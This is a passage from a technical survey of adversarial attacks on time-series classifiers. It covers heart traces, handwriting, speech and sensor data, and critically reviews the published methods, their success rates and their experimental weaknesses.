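DTW often charges nothing for a shift, however long. The Wasserstein distance charges more the further something moves. It treats a series as a row of piles of earth and measures the work needed to turn one row into the other. For single-channel series, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, compute it from running totals:

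$$W(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left| \sum_{j=1}^{i} u_j - \sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j \right|.$$

Moving the peak in $(0,1,0,0,0)$ one step later changes the running totals at one position, so the distance is 1. Moving it two steps later gives a distance of 2. The squared L2 distance is 2 in both cases, and the DTW distance is 0.

The formula gives odd results when a perturbation adds to the readings instead of shifting them in time. Raising the first of 96 readings by 0.1 changes all 96 running totals, while raising the last changes only one, so the same change adds 96 times as much distance at the start as at the end. Jitter that adds 0.1 and −0.1 in turn to all 96 readings produces only half as much distance as raising the first one, because each pair cancels out in the running total. A limit on the Wasserstein distance therefore does little to prevent the square waves that made PGD attacks noticeable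 on heart traces.

The attack is a version of PGD. After each gradient step, it clips every change to an L-infinity limit and then runs a second gradient descent until the series is within the Wasserstein limit. The method therefore still relies on the kind of limit it was meant to replace. Without the clipping, the attack succeeded less often, and in a plotted example with the same Wasserstein distance, the change was easier to see.

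At the best settings, the Wasserstein attack changed the label for 100 percent of series on ECG5000, 74 percent on ECGFiveDays and 62 percent on ECG200. Wang and colleagues report that it usually beat ordinary PGD with a matching L-infinity limit. They set PGD's limit to the largest change in any of the Wasserstein examples, so all of those examples, and others, were within PGD's limit. Where PGD found fewer, its search was poor, perhaps because of its settings. The claim that the Wasserstein examples look more natural rests on a few plotted traces.

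### Editing the timing of handwriting

Changing time instead of values makes more sense for handwriting. A tablet records the pen's position at regular intervals, but a reader sees only the line the pen leaves. If the pen moves along the same line at a different speed, the letter stays the same.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) presents an attack that changes the timing of recorded pen movements. Each round deletes one recorded point and inserts another halfway between two neighbours, so the number of points stays constant. Suppose the pen moves along a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Deleting 2 and inserting 3.5 gives 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, which draws the same line with different timing. On a curve, a deletion cuts off a little of the bend, so repeated edits can alter the shape.

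In each round, the attack deletes the point that contributes most to the network's current prediction and inserts a new one where the contribution is lowest. It estimates these contributions from the gradients and activations of an inner layer, and stops when the label changes or after a maximum number of rounds. Some characters changed class after a single round.

The next table shows recognition accuracy in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The attacker had access only to the first network and tried the same altered characters once on each of the others. Smoothed momentum is a version of BIM designed to transfer between models.

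| Characters | Attack | Known network | Second convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| | PGD | 12.4 | 74.2 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0.7 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| | Smoothed momentum | 67.5 | 71.2 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Temporal editing | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Chinese | None | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
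| | PGD | 53.8 | 75.2 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0.7 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| | Smoothed momentum | 85.3 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| | Temporal editing | 29.2 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack was by far the strongest on the known network. Temporal editing was the strongest on the unseen networks, except that smoothed momentum did slightly better on lower-case letters against the second convolutional network. The Carlini and Wagner attack was at a disadvantage on the unseen networks because it ran with $\kappa = 0$ instead of the larger values that help its examples transfer. PGD could change each coordinate of the Chinese characters by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, while temporal editing had no such limit.

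Tamura and colleagues compared images of the characters before and after each attack. Edited characters kept their smooth strokes, while PGD made the lines visibly shaky. Nobody has yet asked people to read the edited characters, so it is unknown how many remain legible. This gap matters most for complicated characters, where cutting off a bend might turn one character into another.

### Sequences of words

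A written sentence is also a sequence, but its words can't be changed by small amounts. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A dictionary gives each of 10,000 common words a number. Adding 0.1 to word 57 produces 57.1, which doesn't correspond to any word, and word 58 may mean something unrelated.

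The network turns each number into a list of 128 coordinates, which do have a gradient. The gradient indicates how each coordinate should change, but the changed coordinates almost never match those of a real word. The attack therefore searches the dictionary for the word whose difference from the current one is closest in direction to the gradient, and replaces the current word with it. The size of the change is the number of replaced words, much like an L0 distance.

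Replacing about nine words per review made the network misclassify every one of 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71 words. In one example, changing "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" flipped the network's classification. A reader would still recognise a bad review, but would immediately notice that something is wrong with the sentence. Papernot and colleagues left the problem of making such sequences grammatical to later work.

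## Searching with labels alone on time-series classifiers

Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews replaced whole words, but it needed the network's gradient to choose them. Some strong time-series classifiers have no such gradient. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, list COTE, a large ensemble of different classifiers, and nearest neighbour with DTW among the best methods of the time. They consider such models harder to attack than neural networks because the models' internal computation is not differentiable. The boundary attack needs only labels, so it should run on these models unchanged.

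Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has two training series, $(0,1,0,0)$ in class A and $(0,0,0,0)$ in class B, and has to label $(0,h,0,0)$, with $h$ between 0 and 1. The DTW distances are $(1-h)^2$ and $h^2$, so the label is A as long as $h$ is above 0.5. Lowering $h$ from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the label at A, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell that the change helped. But the difference between the two distances, $2h-1$, falls steadily as $h$ is lowered. An attacker who has the training series can compute it and follow its slope, except where the nearest neighbour or the best alignment path switches. The missing gradient is therefore mainly an obstacle for attackers without access to the training data, who are also the attackers that label-only methods suit.

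Direct tests of the boundary attack or HopSkipJump on time series are rare. The three tests described below all use neural networks, which have gradients. A label-only search would be most useful against nearest-neighbour and ensemble classifiers, but these attacks appear to be untested on them.

### Finding a starting point

By default, the untargeted versions of the boundary attack and HopSkipJump start from a blend of the input and uniform noise, as Chen and colleagues describe for HopSkipJump. This does not suit series without a fixed range. In *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020) started the boundary attack from real recordings instead. They attacked a 34-layer ResNet that sorts heart traces of 9,000 readings into the same four classes as in Han and colleagues' study. For each of the 12 combinations of original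 and target class, they drew ten pairs of recordings and started each run from the recording in the target class.

*Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents DBAR, a label-only attack that keeps a random start and has to deal with the unknown scale. DBAR uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to search for a bell-shaped distribution of perturbations with a separate mean and spread for each time step. A perturbation sampled from this distribution with L-infinity size $s$ receives a reward of $1/s$ if it fools the classifier and $-1/s$ if it does not. A change of 0.1 therefore receives 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, while a successful change of 0.5 receives only 2.

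Huang and colleagues started with a spread of 0.5 for images scaled from 0 to 1. They raised it to 80 for time series to make the attack's first success easier to find. In a z-normalised series, that is 80 times the standard deviation.

On ten UCR datasets, DBAR nevertheless fooled a ResNet on an average of 62 percent of series with small perturbations, within a limit of 0.1. BIM, which had full access to the network, averaged 54 percent. DBAR's success rate ranged from 19 percent on a dataset of face outlines to 100 percent on ElectricDevices. Its second-largest lead over BIM, after ElectricDevices, was on a dataset where it fooled the network on 41 percent of series and BIM never succeeded, but the network classified only 30 percent of that dataset correctly before any attack. Huang and colleagues capped the attack at 20,000 queries for images but set no cap for time series, so these success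 rates are weak evidence of its efficiency. They tested the boundary attack and HopSkipJump only on images.

### Independent steps on a smooth curve

The boundary attack draws an independent random number for each reading, so its noise tends to jump from one reading to the next. If each number has a variance of 1, the difference between two neighbours has a variance of 2. Lam and colleagues found that these jumps left "highly visible jaggedness" in heart traces.

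They solved the problem by smoothing the noise with a Hanning filter, a weighted average much like the one in Han and colleagues' attack, before each sideways step. The attack then removes the part of the smoothed noise that points towards or away from the original, so the step stays sideways. With the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the variance of each value drops from 1 to 0.375, and the variance of the differences between neighbouring values drops from 2 to 0.25. The ratio of the second variance to the first falls from 2 to 0.67, so smoothed noise of the same L2 length scores only a third as high as raw noise on ECGadv's smoothness measure.

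A filter five readings wide didn't smooth the noise enough, so Lam and colleagues widened it step by step on the ten worst pairs. The average smoothness score improved up to a width of 41 readings, or 0.14 seconds, and then got worse, presumably because very smooth noise leaves the attack too few directions to search.

The final attack used an average of 31,564 queries. Its perturbations had an average L2 length of 10.9, compared with 28.5 for the white-box attack ECGadv, and were slightly smoother (0.0171 against 0.0204). The smoothness result is more impressive than the L2 result, because the boundary attack minimises L2 distance, whereas ECGadv's main innovation was to penalise roughness instead. Two physicians gave 118 of the 120 altered recordings the same class as the original. Both exceptions were recordings of other rhythms that the attack had disguised as noise. The physicians judged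 the diagnosis and did not look for signs of tampering, so the evidence that the filter hides the attack comes from the smoothness scores and plotted traces.

In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* (2022), Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli ran HopSkipJump on a similar network without smoothing, also starting from real recordings. The table shows L2 distances between the altered and original traces.

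| Query limit | Recordings | Mean | Median | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 43.9 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

At the two lower limits, the median example had noticeable perturbations. At the two higher limits, Nemoto and colleagues thought a viewer could mistake the perturbations for ordinary noise unless the original was alongside. The closest examples looked practically identical to the originals. These are the researchers' own impressions, which they recommended that cardiologists check. Each row also uses different recordings, so the distances show only roughly how much extra queries help.

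High-frequency changes are not always more visible than smooth ones. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) presents SFAttack, which confines its changes to high frequencies and concentrates them on shapelets, short stretches that help distinguish the classes. The attack matched the success of leading methods with perturbations about 17.4 percent smaller. A small, fast change may disappear in a noisy recording but stand out in a clean one, so the jaggedness on heart traces does not prove that every kind of sensor data needs smooth steps.

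### Both attacks on recurrent networks

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest direct test, using both attacks as baselines for TSFool against LSTM networks trained on ten UCR datasets. They left out each attack's best and worst dataset for each measure when averaging, and measured the size of a change relative to the range of the data.

| Attack | Access | Success | Size of change | Seconds per series |
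|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradients | 76.8% | 22.7% | 0.13 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 69.9% | 5.2% | 3.2 |
| Boundary attack | Labels | 79.0% | 3.0% | 9.0 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 83.2% | 3.9% | 12.3 |

The label-only attacks made the smallest changes of any attack tested, including TSFool. They also probably worked better than their success rates suggest. Six of the ten datasets have two classes, and Wang and colleagues seem to have counted a series as a success whenever its final label was wrong. Flipping every prediction then gives a success rate equal to the network's original accuracy, much as on Ham. On ECG200, for example, the network's accuracy and HopSkipJump's success rate were both 74 percent. The two figures also match on three other two-class datasets and are within two points of each other on the remaining two, so HopSkipJump flipped nearly every prediction on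 all six. The same limit lowers the Carlini and Wagner attack's success rate, so its 69.9 percent is weaker evidence of failure than it appears.

On images, HopSkipJump clearly beats the boundary attack when both use the same number of queries. Here the boundary attack was faster and made smaller changes, but both attacks ran with a software library's default settings, not with equal numbers of queries. The boundary attack may also benefit from the short series, which have only 24 to 150 values. On a dataset of 15 longer, two-channel heart recordings, it took 418 seconds per recording, while HopSkipJump took 78.

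### The price of a query

An attack that needs many queries takes a long time against a slow classifier. To label one series, nearest neighbour with DTW fills in a table for each training series. With 1,000 training series of 1,000 steps each, this is a billion entries per query. At a billion entries a second, the 31,564 queries of the smoothed boundary attack would take almost nine hours for a single altered series. A narrow warping window would shorten this considerably.

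Attacks could take even longer if each query required a physical measurement. If an attacker had to make a new 30-second recording for each query to a heart monitor, the same number of queries would take 11 days. Repeated measurements also vary, so the classifier might not return the consistent labels these attacks need. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random outputs, but for images. All three direct tests on time series altered stored data, so the objection about physical measurements remains untested.

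The owner of a classifier can also make it harder to query. Nemoto and colleagues suggest requiring patient identification and limiting how often anyone can query the model for each patient. They warn that attackers could get around such limits with several accounts, and that strict limits could keep out patients who need a diagnosis.

### Training a substitute on labels

Karim and colleagues needed only one query per series, because they attacked a copy of the classifier:

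1. They collected series similar to those the classifier handles and queried it once for the label of each.
2. They trained a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce these labels.
3. They trained a generator that receives a series and the student's gradient and produces an altered series.
4. They tested the altered series on the original classifier.

The generator's loss has two parts. One is the squared size of the change, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The other measures how far the student's probabilities are from a desired set. To make this set, the target class is given 1.5 times the highest original probability, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Karim and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$, from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They trained on one half of each UCR test set and did not use the classifier's training data. ECG200 has 100 test series, so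 copying the classifier took about 50 queries.

Karim and colleagues attacked two classifiers, nearest neighbour with DTW and a convolutional network, each trained on 42 datasets. They report that both were susceptible on all 42, but on some datasets the attack succeeded on only one series. On Trace, the label-only attack fooled neither classifier with the default target class. With another target class, it fooled nearest neighbour on nine series and the convolutional network on one.

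The published results are counts rather than success rates. Out of about 50 ECG200 series, the label-only attack fooled nearest neighbour on 8 and the convolutional network on 4. With direct access to the convolutional network, the generator fooled it on 25. These counts include only series the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and series already in the target class are harder to turn into errors, so the attack had fewer than 50 real opportunities.

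Although nearest neighbour has no gradient, the label-only attack fooled it more easily overall than the convolutional network, and the difference was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). Karim and colleagues also state the opposite, but their counts support this version. Giving the student more information about the classifier, by training it on probabilities based on the DTW distances as well as on the true labels, did not significantly change the number of fooled series.

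The perturbations were large. For the label-only attack on the convolutional network, the mean squared change had a median of 0.12 across datasets. In a z-normalised series, this corresponds to a typical change of 0.35 standard deviations, more than three times the limit that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) extended the method to series with several channels, tested it on 18 datasets and again reported that both kinds of classifier were susceptible.

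Other groups had much less success with substitutes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested a substitute model on UWave, a gesture dataset with eight classes, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023). It produced the chosen wrong class for 33 percent of series on a convolutional network, 2.3 percent on one of the recurrent networks, and 10.9 percent on average across five networks. Their test was harder than Karim and colleagues' because they limited each change to 0.3. Wang and colleagues tried series that had fooled a ResNet on their LSTM networks. On ECG200, the LSTM misclassified 27 percent of these, hardly more than the 26 percent it got wrong without an attack. A substitute saves queries only if it makes similar mistakes to the original, and an attacker cannot know that in advance.

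### Choosing which time steps to change

Ding and colleagues' own attack, BlackTreeS, needs the classifier's output scores and is therefore not a label-only attack. It first looks for the time steps that matter most. To rate a stretch from $t_1$ to $t_2$, it adds a small amount $\eta$ to every value in the stretch and measures how much the loss $r$ changes:

$$s = \left| \frac{r(X + \eta\, e_{t_1:t_2}) - r(X)}{\eta} \right|.$$

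Here $e_{t_1:t_2}$ is 1 inside the stretch and 0 elsewhere. The attack divides the series into four stretches and keeps splitting each into four until it reaches single time steps. Whenever there are more than 20 stretches, it keeps only the 20 with the highest ratings. It then estimates the slope of the loss at each selected step, changes the values there and repeats the process. With labels alone, this search would usually get no information, because a slight change to a short stretch rarely changes the label.

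The number of queries per search grows with the logarithm of the series length, but the search may not save many queries. For 200 steps and one channel, the successive levels take 4, 16, 64 and about 62 queries, nearly 150 in total, while testing every step separately would take 200. The search saves far more with many channels. For 200 steps and 14 channels, testing every value would take 2,800 queries, while the search and the 280 slopes at the selected steps take about 430. An attack may need several such rounds.

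The next table gives the share of series for which BlackTreeS produced the chosen wrong class, averaged over five networks. The last column is for a version that picks the same number of time steps at random.

| Dataset | Steps | Channels | BlackTreeS | Random time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 315 | 3 | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Climate | 200 | 1 | 70.3% | 50.3% |
| Eye | 200 | 14 | 93.8% | 82.3% |

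On UWave, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time against a convolutional network but only 26 and 27 percent of the time against two recurrent ones. A detector caught 14.3 percent of its altered UWave series, compared with 91.8 percent for AutoZOOM, the most successful of the older score-based attacks. PGD, which had full access to the gradients, succeeded 41.6 percent of the time, less than AutoZOOM's 52.3 percent. An attack with exact gradients should not do worse than one that estimates them, so PGD probably ran with poor settings.

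Ding and colleagues argue that changing all values at once in random directions, as HopSkipJump does, gives poor gradient estimates on recurrent networks. Their example is the function $x_1 x_2$, whose gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). Measuring along (1, −1) gives the estimate (1, −1), which is wrong, but measuring along (1, 1) gives (5, 5), and the average of the two is exactly (3, 2). The example therefore shows only that one direction is not enough. HopSkipJump averages many, and it flipped nearly all the LSTM networks' predictions on the two-class datasets.

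*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) still used BlackTreeS as a baseline. The paper studies attacks that change a prediction while keeping its explanation plausible. The attacks could change each value by up to a tenth of the range of its series, which avoids the need for fixed limits. The table shows how often each attack made a transformer predict the chosen wrong class. The first three datasets are synthetic.

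| Dataset | BlackTreeS | PGD | SFAttack | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 74.0% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 1.4% |
| SeqComb-UV | 51.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| SeqComb-MV | 76.5% | 74.5% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| ECG | 93.4% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 9.3% |

BlackTreeS came within two points of PGD on every dataset except LowVar. Random changes of the same maximum size rarely worked, so the networks were not simply fragile. The comparison held the size of the changes equal but not the number of queries, and it did not include the boundary attack or HopSkipJump as baselines. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) presents another black-box method that also relies on scores.

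## One perturbation for many time series

Most attacks on time series compute a separate perturbation for each series, so the attacker must have the series in advance and enough time to attack it. A universal perturbation avoids both requirements.

### One vector per UCR dataset

*Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (Rathore, Basak and colleagues, 2021) computes such a vector for each of 54 UCR datasets. The attacked networks are pre-trained ResNets from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, and the vector changes no value by more than 0.1. The algorithm resembles the one for images, but it skips training series that the network already misclassifies or on which FGSM cannot fool it. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the datasets.

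| Dataset | No attack | Universal vector | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish (outlines) | 97.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Fetal heart traces (Thorax1) | 94.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Meat (spectrographs) | 98.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Trace (simulated) | 100 | 34 | 58 | 52 |
| ECG5000 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 32 |
| FaceAll (outlines) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 |
| RefrigerationDevices | 51.7 | 53.9 | 4 | 1.9 |
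| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| Average of all 54 | 80.2 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 16.0 |

Adding the same universal vector to every series lowered accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets and at least halved it on 31. On the Fish dataset, a vector built from less than 10 percent of the training series had a success rate of 70 percent.

The number of classes probably explains part of the variation. Meat has three classes of equal size, so a vector that sent every series to one of them would leave an accuracy of 33.3 percent, which matches the table. The fetal heart traces have 42 classes and ECG5000 has five. Rathore and colleagues left out all datasets with two classes, where a fixed vector can lower accuracy least, so their average is probably better for an attacker than an average over the whole archive would be.

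Some of the failures seem to come from the search for the vector. On FaceAll, which has well over a thousand test series, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. A vector that changed values by up to 0.1 would normally alter at least a few predictions. The algorithm may have skipped nearly every training series and returned a vector close to zero. BIM has a similar problem on Trace, where adding the universal vector to every series would have worked better than the perturbations BIM found.

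The cap is also looser than the usual one for images. A perturbation that changes every value of a z-normalised series by 0.1 has 10 percent of the series' L2 norm, while the image perturbations from 2016 had about 4 percent of the image's L2 norm.

### Universal perturbations in speech

Speech is a time series with many thousands of readings per second, and it has attracted more work on universal perturbations than any other kind of time series. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes speech. A transcript has no single label to flip, so they counted an attack as successful when the number of inserted, deleted and replaced characters was at least half the length of the original transcript.

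The researchers adapted the image algorithm by replacing DeepFool with repeated sign-gradient steps that increase the loss on the original transcript. The next table shows success rates on new recordings. Its first column gives the perturbation's peak amplitude as a share of the speech's peak amplitude, calculated from the average loudness difference. The researchers built every perturbation on DeepSpeech and then tested it unchanged on a second network, based on WaveNet.

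| Peak relative to speech | Loudness difference | DeepSpeech | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 1.6% | −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 2.4% | −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 3.2% | −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

A difference of 32 decibels is roughly that between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Random noise of the same peak size did much less damage. Abdoli and Koerich (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, found that convolutional networks that classify sounds were similarly vulnerable. Their success rates were above 85.0 percent for targeted attacks and 83.1 percent for untargeted ones. *DUAP* (2026) used a single perturbation to attack speech recognition and speaker recognition together.

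Recordings vary in length, but Neekhara and colleagues' vector always has 150,000 values, or about nine seconds of sound. They trimmed its end for shorter recordings and added zeros for longer ones, so anything said after nine seconds is unperturbed. The vector always starts at the beginning of the recording. Someone playing it through a loudspeaker could not ensure that, and Neekhara and colleagues did not test what happens if it starts late.

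### When the signal starts late

Suppose a simple detector reports a heartbeat whenever a reading exceeds 0.5. The beat $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$ has its peak at the third step, and an attacker hides it by adding $(0,0,-0.6,0,0,0)$, which lowers the peak to 0.4. If the next beat arrives one step later, the sum is

$$(0,0,0,1,0,0) + (0,0,-0.6,0,0,0) = (0,0,-0.6,1,0,0).$$

The detector still finds the peak, and the trace now has an odd dip in front of it.

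An attacker who does not know the delay could lower all six readings by 0.6, which would hide the beat wherever it falls but would raise the L2 length of the change from 0.6 to 1.47. Z-normalisation would also remove this change, because it is a constant shift.

The usual method is to train for the delay. At each step of the search, the attacker moves the perturbation $v$ by a random number of time steps $s$ and maximises the average loss:

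$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[ L\big(f(x + \mathrm{shift}(v,s)),\, y\big) \right].$$

Chen and colleagues used a targeted version of this idea in the second attack of ECGadv, in which an attacker would inject a signal while a heart monitor is recording. They made ten perturbations for each of the 12 combinations of original and target class, then added each perturbation to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the original class, with 200 random shifts. The average success rate was between 97 and 100 percent for every combination, even after the filters that heart monitors apply.

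Those perturbations work across recordings but only within one class, so the attacker has to know the patient's rhythm beforehand. Chen and colleagues also forced the perturbations to exceed a minimum size but did not report sizes for these results, so the high success rates may have required conspicuous changes. The success rate usually fell when the perturbation covered less of the 30-second recording. It fell more slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation, perhaps because one irregular stretch is enough for that diagnosis.

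Chen and colleagues simulated the injection because they lacked the equipment for a physical test. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues built a signal generator and injected perturbations into real sensor readings in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). They changed the diagnosis in only three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes. The classifier they attacked labelled single beats instead of whole recordings, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust simulated success rates.

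### Pulses, loops and prefixes

Speech researchers have tried several other ways to get around the delay. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) also averaged over start times, but kept the perturbation shorter than a second. The attack succeeded in more than 89.6 percent of attempts indoors and 76.0 percent inside vehicles. It targeted systems that recognise speakers and short commands, whose outputs are easier to change to a chosen result than a full transcript.

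An attacker can handle both length and delay by repeating a short pattern. A pattern that repeats every $N$ steps looks the same after a delay of $N$ steps, so at most $N$ different delays matter, and the attacker can continue it for as long as the recording lasts. However, a short pattern has fewer values to optimise. Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023), in *AudioFool*, built such patterns from a list of frequencies and chose the period with a delay of 30 milliseconds in mind, about the time sound takes to travel ten metres.

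On average, these patterns lost less of their effect under shifts than perturbations built directly as waveforms. Fakih and colleagues also call the patterns more potent, but this is true for only one of the two networks they tested. The patterns fooled a convolutional network on 95 to 96 percent of clips, compared with 73 to 78 percent for the waveform perturbations. They fooled a recurrent network on only 51 to 53 percent, compared with 60 to 74 percent for the waveform perturbations.

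Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) tested training for delay most directly, in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*. They played a one-second perturbation in a loop against a classifier of ten spoken commands, and trained one version of the perturbation with random time shifts and one without. The version trained without shifts changed 35 percent of the correct predictions when it started on time, but fewer than 15 percent at every other offset they tried. The version trained with shifts changed between about 30 and 37 percent at all offsets, so training for delay barely weakened the attack even when it started on time. The pattern was similar for electrical emissions from household devices, where the perturbation trained with shifts changed 70 to 73 percent of predictions regardless of the offset.

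Although both perturbations had a tenth of the power of the speech, the better one failed on about two thirds of the commands. The search restricted the perturbation to frequencies that occur in the speech, which makes it harder to filter out but gives the attacker fewer perturbations to choose from.

An attacker can also avoid adding anything to the speech. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, place a sound of about one second in front of it:

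$$x' = \hat{x} \oplus x,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two recordings end to end. The prefix $\hat{x}$ overlaps with no words, so neither their timing nor the length of the recording matters. It can imitate a notification tone or a car horn, and the search makes it robust to playback through a loudspeaker. Across 13 speech recognisers, the prefix forced a chosen transcript in 93.4 percent of digital tests and 89.5 percent of tests over the air.

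The prefix must come at the start of the recogniser's input, so timing still matters to the attacker. The attack also relies on a model that accepts input of any length and lets early sounds affect later output. A classifier with a fixed window of 286 readings can fit an extra second only if other readings are dropped.

### Photographs are not aligned either

Photographs are not aligned with one another either, so the heartbeat example alone may not explain why universal perturbations should suit images better than time series. A tiger cat can be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, yet the same vector fools a network on most ImageNet photographs. The vector works wherever the cat is because it contains its own pattern, which the network detects in many positions.

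Neekhara and colleagues' results strengthen the objection. Words fall at different times in every recording, yet one fixed vector still ruined 89 percent of the transcripts. Misalignment between inputs therefore doesn't by itself prevent one perturbation from working on many of them, whether they are speech or photographs. The heartbeat attack fails because it only cancels one feature at one time step and adds no pattern of its own.

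Whether the model responds the same way to a pattern wherever it occurs is more important, but there is little evidence on this. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across images. Without training for shifts, Coda and colleagues' time-series perturbation lost more than half of its effect when shifted, which suggests that shifting weakens perturbations more on time series than on images. But the two groups used different measures and perturbation sizes, and neither ran the same test on both kinds of data.

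The way Coda and colleagues prepared their data may also have contributed to the loss. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, which shows its frequencies over time, and used a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The spectrogram had separate real and imaginary parts, which depend on exact timing. Delaying a 1,000-hertz tone by half a millisecond reverses the sign of both parts but doesn't change its loudness. A network that received only the loudness of each frequency might have tolerated the delay better.

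The networks in Rathore and colleagues' study average their final features over time, so they should tolerate shifts fairly well, but an attack may still fail after a shift. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* points out that an adversarial example can disappear when the window moves, if it depends on parts of a convolutional network that respond differently at different positions. Rathore and colleagues do not report moving their vectors, which would have been an easy and informative test. Many UCR series are neatly aligned, so results on them are weak evidence about recordings that start at arbitrary times.

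### TSA-STAT

A fixed vector makes the same change to a strong signal and a weak one. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) replaces the vector with a shared formula whose effect depends on the input. This method, TSA-STAT, from the same group as DTW-AR, also replaces the Lp limit on the size of the change.

The new limit applies to statistical features $S_i$ of the whole series. The altered series $X'$ must satisfy

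$$|S_i(X') - S_i(X)| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every feature } S_i,$$

separately for each channel. Belkhouja and Doppa used the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of values is, and kurtosis how much of it lies in the extremes. The root mean square adds almost nothing, because its square is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

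The shared formula is a polynomial, which acts on each value separately:

$$X' = a_0 + a_1 X + a_2 X^2.$$

Every time step and channel has its own coefficients. If $a_1$ is 0.5 at the second step and 1 elsewhere, and the other coefficients are 0, then $(0,1,0)$ becomes $(0,0.5,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$ becomes $(0,1,0)$. The formula halves both peaks, while a fixed vector would lower both by the same amount.

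The search minimises the sum of two losses. One is Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, with a $\kappa$ of 20, and the other adds up the changes in the features. For a chosen target class, the universal algorithm keeps a separate set of coefficients for each class the network might predict, and works through the training series:

1. If the network already assigns the series to the target class, go on to the next series.
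2. Otherwise, take the coefficients that belong to the predicted class.
3. Compute the gradient of the combined loss with respect to these coefficients and change them slightly to reduce it.

To attack a new series, the attacker looks up its predicted class and applies the polynomial for that class. This avoids the one-class limit, but the perturbations are less universal than those in the image work because the attacker must know each input's predicted class.

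### Can a series keep its statistics and lose its meaning?

Mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis do not depend on the order of the values, so shuffling a series leaves them unchanged. The regular and irregular pulse trains that DTW could not distinguish, $(0,1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1,0,0,0,1,0)$, each contain three ones and six zeros, so they also have the same TSA-STAT features.

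SyntheticControl, one of the paper's datasets, is a clearer example because it has a class of rising series and a class of falling ones. Reversing a rising series produces a falling one with identical features. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself and so depends on order, but left it out of their final set of features. Autocorrelation would distinguish the two pulse trains but not a series from its reversal, because reversing a series doesn't change its autocorrelation.

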